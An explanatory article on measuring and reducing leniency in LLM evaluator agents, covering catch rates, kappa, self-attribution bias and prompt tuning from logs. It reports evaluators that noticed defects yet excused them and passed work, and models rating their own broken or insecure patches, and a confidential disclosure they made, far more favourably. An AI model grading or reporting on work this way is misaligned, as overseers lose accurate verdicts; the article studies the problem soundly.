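# Calibrating an LLM evaluator agent against human judgement

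## What an evaluator agent is and how its errors are counted

An evaluator agent is a language model that tests and grades work, usually produced by another language model. Developers use evaluator agents because human checking is slow and expensive. For *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), people spent an estimated 200 hours grading the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. An evaluator's verdict can decide whether software is released or sent back for repair, and which model ranks first in a benchmark, so its errors affect those decisions. The most common complaint is leniency, a consistent tendency to grade work higher than people do.

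Take a small case. Someone asks a model for a web app that stores recipes and turns a week's meals into a shopping list. The model that writes the app is the generator. A second model, the evaluator, gets the same request and the address of the running app. It opens the app in a browser, adds a couple of recipes, looks at the list and returns a verdict, pass or fail. (One and the same model can fill both roles.)

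The evaluator works from a prompt, the standing instructions its developer wrote. The prompt usually contains a rubric, which lists the grading criteria and what counts as passing or failing each one. An evaluator can check a criterion like "Two recipes that each need 100 g of butter produce one line reading 200 g", but given "The shopping list works well", it has to decide for itself what counts as working well. Vague rubrics like this produce inconsistent judgments, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

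### Reading the work and operating it

Some evaluators, called judges, grade only text, such as the generator's code or written answer, without operating the app. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of LLM judges, scored them by how often a randomly chosen model and a randomly chosen person gave the same vote on the same question.

An evaluator agent has tools. *LiveEvalBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated websites, lists the usual ones as inspecting files, running code and browsing pages. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, gives the reason for the extra expense of using them. A model that sees only a finished answer cannot check a claim about many steps against the websites where those steps took place, and on long tasks it accepts answers it should reject. With the recipe app, a judge might find a function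 that merges ingredients and conclude that merging works, whereas an agent can add two recipes and see whether butter is listed once or twice.

Each run of an evaluator leaves a log, the full record of its actions, what it saw, its reasoning where visible, and its verdict. A run's log differs from the final state of whatever the run was meant to produce. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A generator can likewise end its run with a message that saved recipes survive a page reload. An evaluator that accepts this message as evidence has graded a claim about the app without testing the app.

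### Two senses of calibration

Calibrating an evaluator means bringing its verdicts into line with a person's. Anthropic describes the goal as "little divergence between the human grading and model grading". Each case where the two verdicts differ is one divergence.

In statistics, a forecaster is "calibrated" when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the builds given a 70% chance of being sound turn out to be sound. If a person would pass 70 builds out of 100, an evaluator that gave every build a 70% chance would be perfectly calibrated in this sense but useless for telling a good build from a bad one. An evaluator that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives no probabilities, so the statistical sense does not apply to it.

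### Two ways to pass a bad build

Suppose the shopping list in the recipe app empties whenever the user reloads the page. In one run, the evaluator reloads the page and logs the empty list, but passes the app because it judges that the main features work and the problem is minor. In another run, it adds one recipe, sees a list appear and stops without reloading the page, so it misses the defect. Anthropic reports both kinds of failure, excusing a real defect and testing too shallowly to find one, in early runs of a web-testing evaluator built on Claude.

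Both runs end in the same verdict, and we can tell them apart only by reading the log. A stricter standard for passing would help with the defect the evaluator excused but not with the one it missed, since an evaluator cannot mark an app down for a fault it never saw.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and kappa

Measuring leniency takes a set of builds that a person has graded too. Two rates then describe the evaluator's errors. The catch rate is the share of the work people fail that the evaluator also fails. The false alarm rate is the share of the work people pass that the evaluator fails. (Papers use other names, depending on whether "positive" means a good build or a defective one. Jain and colleagues report the catch rate as the "true negative rate".)

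Suppose a person grades 100 builds of the recipe app, passing 70 and failing 30. The evaluator passes all 70 good builds but fails only 12 of the 30 bad ones.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Person fails | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The evaluator and the person agree on 70 + 12 = 82 of the 100 builds, so raw agreement is 82%. The catch rate is 12/30, or 40%, and the false alarm rate is 0/70, or 0%. The evaluator lets through 18 of the 30 builds it should stop, even though its raw agreement is close to the median that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports between model and expert, which is 83% over 13 studies. An evaluator that passed every build without opening the app would still agree with the person 70% of the time.

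Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for agreement of that empty kind. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) gives the formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a paper on models that interpret satellite images, explains p_e as the agreement two graders would reach if each guessed according to its own habits. In the example, the person passes 70% of builds and the evaluator passes 88%. Guessing at those rates, they would both pass a build 0.70 × 0.88 = 61.6% of the time and both fail it 0.30 × 0.12 = 3.6% of the time, so p_e is 0.652. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.652) / (1 − 0.652), about 0.48. For the evaluator that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.70, so kappa is 0.

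Papers differ on whether a kappa of 0.48 is good. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) labels values from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", while *Replacing Judges with Juries* uses that word only for values above 0.6. Human experts also fall short of perfect agreement, which is a kappa of 1. Two experts in *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, agreed with each other at a mean kappa of 0.43. Kappa is also consistently lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and found a gap of 34 to 41 points for every judge.

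### The same agreement with opposite errors

Raw agreement also doesn't show which kind of error an evaluator makes. A second evaluator might fail all 30 bad builds but also wrongly fail 18 of the 70 good ones. Like the first, it would agree with the person on 82 builds, but its catch rate would be 100%, its false alarm rate about 26% and its kappa about 0.63. A team using it would waste time repairing good apps, rather than shipping broken ones as it would with the first evaluator.

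*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares an evaluator that reads a web page's code with one that uses the page. Each of its 502 test cases has the page's code, a task to verify and a label for whether the page supports the task. GPT-4.1 judged the cases by reading the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, a model that operates graphical interfaces, tried the tasks on the page. Both were right on 75.1% of cases, but they made different errors. The reported precision and recall imply that the code reader caught roughly 57% of the unsupported tasks and raised false alarms on about 10% of the supported ones, while the agent caught roughly 81% and raised false alarms on about 30%. The code reader found code that looked relevant but could not tell whether it ran properly. The agent sometimes got lost in the interface and counted its own navigation errors as faults in the page. Both models date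 from the first half of 2025 and newer agents navigate better, but the example shows that an evaluator with a browser does not necessarily make fewer mistakes than one without.

Jain and colleagues' study gives starker evidence that judges are lenient. In it, 14 models released up to mid-2025 graded feedback on the student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Overall accuracy stayed high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such a set, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

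### How the mix of good and bad work changes the figures

That last comparison depends on the share of builds the person fails, so a better generator can make the same evaluator look better. The first evaluator catches 40% of the builds the person fails and raises no false alarms. If the person fails half of the builds, agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.40. If the person fails a tenth, agreement rises to 94% and kappa to 0.55.

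Kappa can also fall without the evaluator getting worse. When nearly all the work belongs in one class and there are some false alarms, kappa may collapse while raw agreement stays high. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its lopsided test sets. It traces the paradox to a 1990 paper by Cicchetti and Feinstein.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of good work that the evaluator passes. They derive it from Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate and ranks evaluators in the same order. J is 0 for an evaluator that passes everything and 0.40 for the one in the example, whatever the mix; balanced accuracy puts the same two at 50% and 70%. Their argument starts from what an evaluator does to a comparison. Write c for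 the catch rate, f for the false alarm rate and x for the true share of bad builds. The evaluator then fails a share

y = c·x + f·(1 − x)

If two generators' true rates of bad builds differ by Δx, the rates the evaluator reports differ by (c − f)·Δx, or J times as much. In the example, a generator that improves from 30 bad builds in a hundred to 20 appears to improve from 12 to 8.

For tuning an evaluator, the share of bad builds it catches and the share of good builds it fails are more useful than J, which combines them. A J of 0.40 can describe an evaluator that catches every bad build but fails 60% of the good ones, or one that passes every good build but misses 60% of the bad ones. The first is too strict and the second too lenient, so they need opposite corrections. Collot and colleagues want one number because they are choosing among judges, and two numbers may rank a pair of judges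 differently.

Even when an evaluator's error rates are good, a large share of the builds it passes can be bad, which matters to someone about to ship. In the running example, 18 of the 88 builds it passed are bad, about 20%. Xu and colleagues compared their evaluator with a human grader on 100 answers and found 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.84. The evaluator caught 83 of the 87 answers that the person failed (95%) and raised no false alarms. But the person passed only 13 answers, so the four that the evaluator wrongly passed made up nearly a quarter of its 17 passes, though these counts are small.

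A high kappa also does not make the evaluator's scores safe to use as they are. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality. With pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa made spurious differences rarer but did not eliminate them.

### What the person has to look at

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) reports error counts for an evaluator that clicks through web apps. A coding agent extends an app request by request, and after each request a browser agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries out short tests, returning yes, partial or no. Research engineers graded 300 of these test runs without seeing the browser agent's verdicts. Exact agreement was 87.7% and kappa was 0.72. Counting anything short of a full pass as a fail, the browser agent caught 71 of the 88 runs that the engineers failed (81%) and wrongly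 failed 8 of the 212 that they passed (4%). This is far better than the judges in *Beyond Consensus* did, but the browser agent had an easier job because each test specified what to do and what result to expect, so it did not have to decide where to look.

The engineers graded mostly from the agent's screenshots and recorded actions. Agreement was 95% on the 261 runs where that was enough, and 38.5% on the other 39, where they opened the app themselves. Nukrai and colleagues point out that these 39 runs were selected for being ambiguous, so the lower figure is weak evidence of the evaluator's accuracy in general.

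How the person grades an app affects whether shallow testing is counted as an error. If the recipe app's list disappears on reload but the evaluator never reloaded the page, a person who grades the app by reading the evaluator's log won't see the defect either. Both pass the app, and the missed defect goes into the table as an agreement. The person can find a defect in the log if the evaluator noticed it and then excused it, but a defect the evaluator never discovered lowers the catch rate only if the person has used the app independently.

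## Why an evaluator excuses defects it has found

To grade a recipe app whose shopping list empties on reload, an evaluator has to notice the defect, judge how serious it is, and reach a verdict that reflects that judgement. It can fail at any of these steps. If its log never mentions the empty list, it failed to notice the defect. If it logs the empty list as a cosmetic issue, it noticed the defect but misjudged its severity. If it writes that losing shopping lists makes the app unusable and then passes the app, its verdict contradicts its own assessment.

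Each failure needs a different repair. The lenient evaluator in the running example passed 18 of the 30 builds that the person failed. Suppose its logs show that it missed the defect in 7 of those 18, called it minor in 8, and called it serious but still passed the build in 3. Requiring it to fail any build with a defect it calls serious would raise the catch rate from 12 builds in 30 to 15 (50%). Also correcting how it judges severity would raise the rate to 23 (77%). The 7 builds where it missed the defect would still pass.

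Anthropic's evaluator found real defects and then excused them, so it failed either in weighing the defects or in reaching a verdict. An evaluator may fail this way because it goes easy on work it takes to be its own, because it considers defects less serious than people do, or because its verdict doesn't follow from its critique.

### Checking that the evaluator noticed the defect

A correct verdict is weak evidence that the evaluator noticed the defect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer relies on a clause that is no longer in force. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, one Qwen model caught 62% of the faults and a Gemma model caught 76%. When the complaint had to give the right reason, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. The models also flagged many correct answers, so they probably caught some faults only because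 they tend to complain. The stricter figures are rough, since the program that checked the reasons agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, found a similar gap in judges that choose the better of two answers, one of which contains a planted error. For the correct choices only, they had another model check whether the judge's explanation identified the relevant error or point of comparison. On a set of hard cases, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations did, but only 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A judge may respond to an error that it doesn't write down, so this check tests only the explanation. Still, a study of why evaluators excuse defects should count only the cases where the defect is recorded in the log.

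Some scores look lenient because the evaluator missed defects, not because it excused them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded legal exam papers written by other models. Although it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the best paper 90 points and the worst 85. The human committee's scores for the papers by GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a Polish model, differed by 29 points. GPT-4o overlooked most of the many legal and logical weaknesses the committee listed.

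Polished writing seems to make errors harder to notice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 proofs on which a model grader disagreed most with people, and found that 80% looked sophisticated but contained fundamental logical errors. Without supporting material such as a reference solution, the grader scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average.

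### Judging its own work

The idea that a model judges its own work too leniently comes from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity as the cause. Judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, and a model's own output usually fits that description.

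A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that this accounts for much of the self-preference of stronger models. Roytburg and colleagues instead attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to the difficulty judges have in assessing the answers.

Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference without using prose, so the models had no style to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, Chae and colleagues found an average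 self-preference of 0.003 points.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) controls for quality in another way, by holding the work fixed and changing only where it appears in the conversation. It builds on a 2025 finding by Tsui and colleagues that models correct errors from an outside source but fail to correct identical errors in their own output. Because the errors are identical, a difference in quality cannot explain this "self-correction blind spot".

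Khullar and colleagues compared three ways of asking a chat model to rate a piece of work, testing ten models on software patches and on actions such as sending email. In the baseline, the user pastes the work into a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the "previous turn" format, the work appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response. Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a more favourable rating in either of the last two formats than in the baseline.

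For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software issues and rated them out of 10. Each issue comes with tests that show whether a patch works, so Khullar and colleagues could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

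AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the ratings ordered about 1 pair of patches in 100 wrongly in a fresh context, and 8 to 11 pairs in 100 when the model reviewed its own turn. These figures appear to come from one pairing of models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rather than from an average over all ten. Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, but not in every setting.

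The fall in AUROC also shows that the models raised their ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left the patches in the same order and AUROC at 0.99. A developer therefore can't undo the bias just by requiring a higher score for a pass.

The effect was sometimes extreme. In one setting, where planted comments had encouraged security flaws in the patches, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it was attributed to them. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 out of 10 after making the disclosure itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

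Merely telling a model that it wrote the work had little effect. When Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user's turn and changed only the stated author, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten. They also found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the harmfulness of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

The most important factor was whether the model had really produced the work. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch into the reviewing model's earlier turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Developers who test a self-reviewing agent on stored examples would therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get about 0.9 in use.

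Chae and colleagues did find an effect of stated authorship. They took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled them "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, no matter who had made them, and all ten judges showed the difference. The conflict with Khullar and colleagues' result is smaller than it seems, because 0.4 points is about 7% of the range on a scale from 1 to 7, while half a point out of ten is 5%. A label may also influence judgements of taste, such as which story elements go well together, more than judgements of whether a patch is insecure.

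There are two limits to what self-attribution bias can explain here. First, Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks rather than long agent runs, and all their models date from August 2025 or earlier. Second, they compared ratings, which do not show which step failed. A model that rates its own leak 0 out of 10 may have overlooked the leak, or it may have noticed the leak and found a justification for it, which is the only case that counts as an excuse.

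### Misjudging how serious a defect is

Self-attribution cannot explain leniency towards work that people wrote. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 mathematics problems. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer, and a reference solution with points for each step, and had to analyse the student's steps before scoring them. The judges also graded 224 answers that language models had written to the same problems, and experts marked both sets.

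| Grader | Same score as the expert, student answers | Off by 2 or more points, student answers | Off by 2 or more points, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | not reported |

A second person who used the rubric gave the same score on 82% of the answers and was never off by two points, so the rubric left little room for honest disagreement. The judges' errors were much larger, though they were smaller on answers written by language models, which are what most evaluator agents grade.

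These figures count errors in both directions, so they do not establish leniency. Evidence for that has to come from the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more. A model proposed a cause for each disagreement, and experts corrected the labels. The experts attributed 26 cases (41%) to the severity of an error, usually because Gemini gave credit for work that followed from a mistake. In another 20 (31%), the expert penalised a gap in the logic more heavily than Gemini did. The remaining 18 (28%) concerned skipped steps or unusual presentation.

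Gemini identified the gaps in the student's work in the example that Mao and colleagues publish from their 20 logic cases, although they define that group partly by gaps that the model overlooks. The student had to find when a sequence is geometric, but checked only the first few terms instead of proving the general case, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini recorded both faults and took off one point for the missing proof and three for the second part, so it gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

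In a starker example from the severity group, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but still gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Gemini's justification was "error carried forward", a marking convention under which a student loses points for a mistake only once and can still earn credit for later steps that follow from it. The convention is legitimate, but the rubric did not allow it here, and the expert held that the mistake invalidated most of the later work. An evaluator of the recipe app would do the same as Gemini if it found that the app added up ingredients wrongly but gave full marks for printing and sharing the resulting list.

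This example also shows that weighing and deciding can be hard to separate. The experts classified it under severity, but Gemini called the error "major" and still gave the answer 11 out of 14, a strangely high score when a major error appears near the start. Gemini could equally have weighed the error correctly and then failed to reflect its severity in the score.

In a third case, Gemini found that a student had not written out the algebra behind a result, but accepted the student's mention of the law of cosines as implying it. It gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. A web-testing evaluator makes the same kind of charitable guess when it finds a button that has no effect and assumes that the feature works elsewhere. These examples were selected to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is.

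A judge that already identifies an error gains little from checking again. When Mao and colleagues added an explicit verification phase to Gemini's prompt, the share of answers on which its score was off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. With a vote among several agents, the share was 31.2%. Adding two graded answers to the same problem as examples in the prompt still left both Gemini and Qwen below 40% exact agreement with the experts.

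Judges can also be lenient towards other models' work. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared the scores that seven models and 48 experts gave to university-level proofs written by five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored up to 0.18 too high on average, Qwen 2.5 Max up to 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. None of the five models that wrote the proofs came from the developers of Qwen or Llama, so these two judges were not favouring themselves or a closely related model. However, average scores don't show whether the judges missed the errors or found them and excused them.

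People do not always agree about severity either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports the marks for a Thai bar-exam answer that never cited the decisive legal provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Three models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and one of them called the missing provision decisive but still placed the answer in a band for correct answers with acceptable reasoning. The models excused a fatal omission if the first examiner was right, but were slightly harsh by the standard of the other two. This is only one answer, but it contrasts with the student exams, where the rubric assigned points to each step and two people rarely disagreed. We need a rule about severity that people apply consistently before we can say that an evaluator has misjudged how severe a defect is.

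### Verdicts that contradict their own critiques

An evaluator might also describe a defect correctly but return a verdict that doesn't follow from the description. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, audited judges for this. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, graded answers to medical and scientific questions. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge wrote a critique and a true-or-false verdict. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict.

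Under the auditor's instructions, a "true" verdict is consistent only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion, and a "false" verdict is consistent if the critique identifies at least one missing or wrong part. A critique too vague to justify the verdict counts as inconsistent.

How consistently a judge's verdict matched its critique depended on the form of the verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared formats across eight combinations of two answering models, two judges and two subjects. In seven of the eight, true-or-false verdicts matched their critiques more often than ratings from 0 to 10 did. A judge that has to express "one requirement is missing" as a number has more ways to get it wrong. Consistency also depended on whether the judge wrote the critique or the verdict first.

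Grading all the criteria in one call, rather than one call per criterion, made the smaller judge substantially less consistent and had mixed results for the larger one. The smaller judge also became more permissive, accepting more criteria that were met and more that were not, and this shift was largest in the early and middle parts of the rubric. A developer whose evaluator writes sound critiques but passes too much could therefore try grading one criterion at a time. This evidence comes from small judges, though, and Zhang and colleagues took the correct verdicts from three stronger models rather than from people.

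An inconsistency rate both overcounts and undercounts excuses. It includes judges that praise an answer but fail it, and judges that write too little to justify any verdict. It misses some excuses because the audit can find a verdict that contradicts the critique, but not a critique that understates the defect. For example, an evaluator might write "the list empties on reload, but this is minor" and return "true". If the criterion is "The shopping list survives a page reload", the evaluator has contradicted itself and the auditor should flag it. But the same critique supports a pass on the criterion "The app is good enough to release", because the evaluator has argued that the defect doesn't matter.

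### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

The simplest test is to have the same model judge the same work twice, once in the conversation where it produced the work and once in a fresh context, and to compare the logs as well as the scores. If the evaluator mentions the empty shopping list only in the fresh context, self-attribution affects what it notices. If it mentions the defect both times but calls it minor only in the original conversation, self-attribution affects how seriously it rates the defect. If it calls the defect minor both times, authorship does not explain the leniency. The model must have produced the work itself, because the bias often vanishes with borrowed examples (Khullar et al.).

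Another test shows whether the evaluator misjudges how serious defects are or reaches the wrong verdict after judging them correctly. The evaluator first lists its findings, with evidence and a severity label for each but no verdict. A short program then applies a fixed rule, for instance that one serious defect means a fail. If the resulting verdicts match the person's, the evaluator had judged severity correctly but reached the wrong verdicts. If they don't match, a person who sees only the findings can replace the severity labels, and the program can apply the rule again. Any improvement is then due to the corrected labels.

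*SnapJudge* (2026) comes close to the first half of this procedure. It prompts GPT-5.6 Sol to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then rate severity from 0 to 10 by how much work a correction would take. A gap that a careful reader could repair in one line scores 3 or 4. The average score was 7.08 on 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 4.23 on 13 that reviewers had called correct. If a score of 5 or above counted as a fail, the judge would catch 12 of the 17 flawed proofs (71%) and wrongly fail 2 of the 13 sound ones (15%). The sample is small, and we can't credit the result to the severity scale without a comparison to the same judge under an ordinary prompt. The model also still used its own judgement to assign severity, which a fixed rule would have prevented.

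Fixed rules can also cause errors. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* sometimes punished one conceptual error twice, by withholding the points for several steps and then deducting more for a "major error". A proof with substantial progress could end up with 0 out of 7. *SnapJudge*'s prompt guards against this with the instruction "Severity does not accumulate." A rule for the recipe app would likewise have to specify whether a list that empties on reload, and so can't be printed or shared afterwards, counts as one defect or three.

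Using a separate evaluator removes one of the three explanations, self-attribution. The evaluator can be the same model, as long as it works in a separate context. Khullar and colleagues used a fresh conversation as their baseline, and they recommend moving the work into one before asking for a rating. A developer could also tell the evaluator that another model wrote the work, which lowered scores in Chae and colleagues' experiment. But it lowered them for selections of matched quality regardless of their source, so there is no reason to expect the evaluator to distinguish good builds from bad ones any better, and the false alarm rate could rise along with the catch rate.

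A separate evaluator can still contradict its own critique or misjudge severity, as Gemini did with answers that students had written.

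## The case for tuning the evaluator by hand from its logs

A developer who disagrees with an evaluator's verdicts can edit its prompt and run it again. The case for doing this by hand depends on two claims. The first is that it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator self-critical. The second is that only a person who reads the logs can see why a verdict went wrong.

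### Why tune a separate evaluator

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic found it "far more tractable" to tune a separate evaluator than to make a generator criticise its own work (*Harness design for long-running application development*, March 2026). The separate evaluator was still lenient, because it too was a language model and inclined to grade model-written work generously. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two of his colleagues that draws on the same experiments, offers the analogy of a diner who can tell that a meal is bad without being able to cook a better one.

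Separating the evaluator from the generator also lets a developer measure the effect of a prompt edit. When a generator reviews its own work, its prompt affects both what it builds and how it reviews the result. If a developer tells it to be more self-critical, its next app will also be different, so the developer can't tell whether the reviewing improved. A separate evaluator can grade the same saved app under both the old and new prompts.

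Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products, write in their question-and-answer guide *AI Evals* that using the same model as generator and evaluator is usually fine. They recommend trying another model only if the evaluator's verdicts can't be made to agree with people's.

### The Anthropic harness and how its evaluator was tuned

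A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and controls the order of the work. Rajasekaran's harness has three agents, all running on Claude. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The generator builds the app one feature at a time. The evaluator clicks through the running app with Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, and also tests the app's server and database. Before each stage of the build, the generator and evaluator agree on how to test the result. The evaluator then scores the work on several criteria. If any score is below the threshold, the evaluator sends the work back with a list of faults.

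Claude was a poor evaluator at first. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched it identify real problems, rationalize them as minor, and approve the work. Prabaker and Wilson likewise describe early versions that found bugs and deferred them instead of requiring a fix. To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, found places where its judgement differed from his own, and edited the prompt to address them. He repeated this for several rounds until the evaluator graded "in a way that I found reasonable".

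He then gave the same request, for a program that makes retro video games, to the harness and to a single agent. The single agent's program looked finished. It had an editor for drawing characters, and the characters appeared on screen in play mode, but the arrow keys and the space bar did nothing because the code connecting the characters to the running game was broken.

The harness took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent. Its game worked, though Rajasekaran's character overlapped a platform after landing on it, and he got stuck behind a wall that was too high to jump. The evaluator had started the game and tried to play it, so it would almost certainly have noticed if the arrow keys did nothing. It also found subtler bugs, including a logic error affecting the delete key and a server fault that, according to Prabaker and Wilson, passed the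 unit tests but could have broken the app in production.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tuning because it is between a whole harness and a single agent, with one run of each. The harness's planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, and the harness cost far more to run. To isolate the effect of tuning, Rajasekaran would have had to run the same harness with the untuned evaluator.

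His report that the evaluator's grading improved from round to round is better evidence for the tuning, but he was the only judge of that improvement. He published no catch rate, false alarm rate or kappa, and he doesn't say how many logs he read. He says the tuned evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features.

The benefit also depends on the model. When Rajasekaran moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the generator could do more without help. The evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator handled reliably, but it remained useful on harder ones. A prompt written to correct one model's habits may not suit the next, so a developer who tunes by hand should expect to repeat at least part of the work after each upgrade.

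### What a person can find in a log

An agreement figure shows how often the evaluator's verdicts differ from the human labels, but not why. Husain and Shankar name three common causes: vague instructions, information that the judge never received, and mistakes in the human labels. Only the first is a fault in the prompt's wording. Suppose an evaluator has only one user account, so it can't log in as the recipient to test a recipe app's sharing feature, and it passes the app even though sharing is broken. Rewording its instructions wouldn't give it a second account, but someone reading the log would soon notice that it needed one. For this reason, Husain and Shankar advise developers to inspect several disagreements by hand before they try automatic tuning.

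A person can also discover that the standard was wrong. Husain and Shankar use the term "criteria drift" for the way people change their idea of good work as they see more of it. Their example is a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might realise only after reading a few conversations that this process frustrates customers. A program that revises a prompt to match existing labels would keep matching the old standard, because those labels don't reflect the reviewer's change of mind.

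An agent can also help analyse the logs. Prabaker and Wilson mention saving logs to files so that another agent can inspect them and suggest changes to the prompt. Husain and Shankar let an agent search for more examples of a failure after a person has annotated at least 30 runs. They leave it to people to do the first reading, review any failure categories that a model proposes, label the data used for testing, and diagnose causes. This division is sensible, because a model that reads "unlikely to matter" in an evaluator's log may accept the excuse, as the evaluator did. A person still has to decide which verdicts are wrong and check any explanation a model proposes.

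### Reviewing the logs step by step

A review should include runs that the evaluator passed. Missed and excused defects both end in a pass, so the only wrong verdicts among the failed runs are false alarms. In the running example of 100 recipe apps, the evaluator failed 12, all of them bad, so those 12 logs contain no wrong verdicts to correct. A random 20 of its 88 passes would contain about four bad builds.

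The reviewer can add runs that look suspicious. If the log of a pass contains "minor", "edge case" or "unlikely", the evaluator may have excused a problem, and a pass after very few actions may reflect shallow testing. Husain and Shankar recommend such targeted searches for rare failures, but they keep some random runs in every batch because a search finds only the kinds of failure the reviewer already has in mind. They suggest a pool of about 100 varied runs and advise continuing until new runs stop revealing new kinds of failure.

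Before opening a log, the reviewer uses the app and writes down a verdict with reasons, because seeing the evaluator's opinion first could influence the reviewer's own. Husain and Shankar withhold an agent's suggestions during the first 30 runs for this reason. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) also hid a judge's initial scores during labelling of the 540 cases used to tune it. Using the app also exposes defects that don't appear in the log. In an earlier guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024), Husain recommends writing the reasons in enough detail for a new employee to understand them. The reviewer can then reuse them in the evaluator's prompt as a worked failure case, an example that shows defective work, the right verdict and the reason for it.

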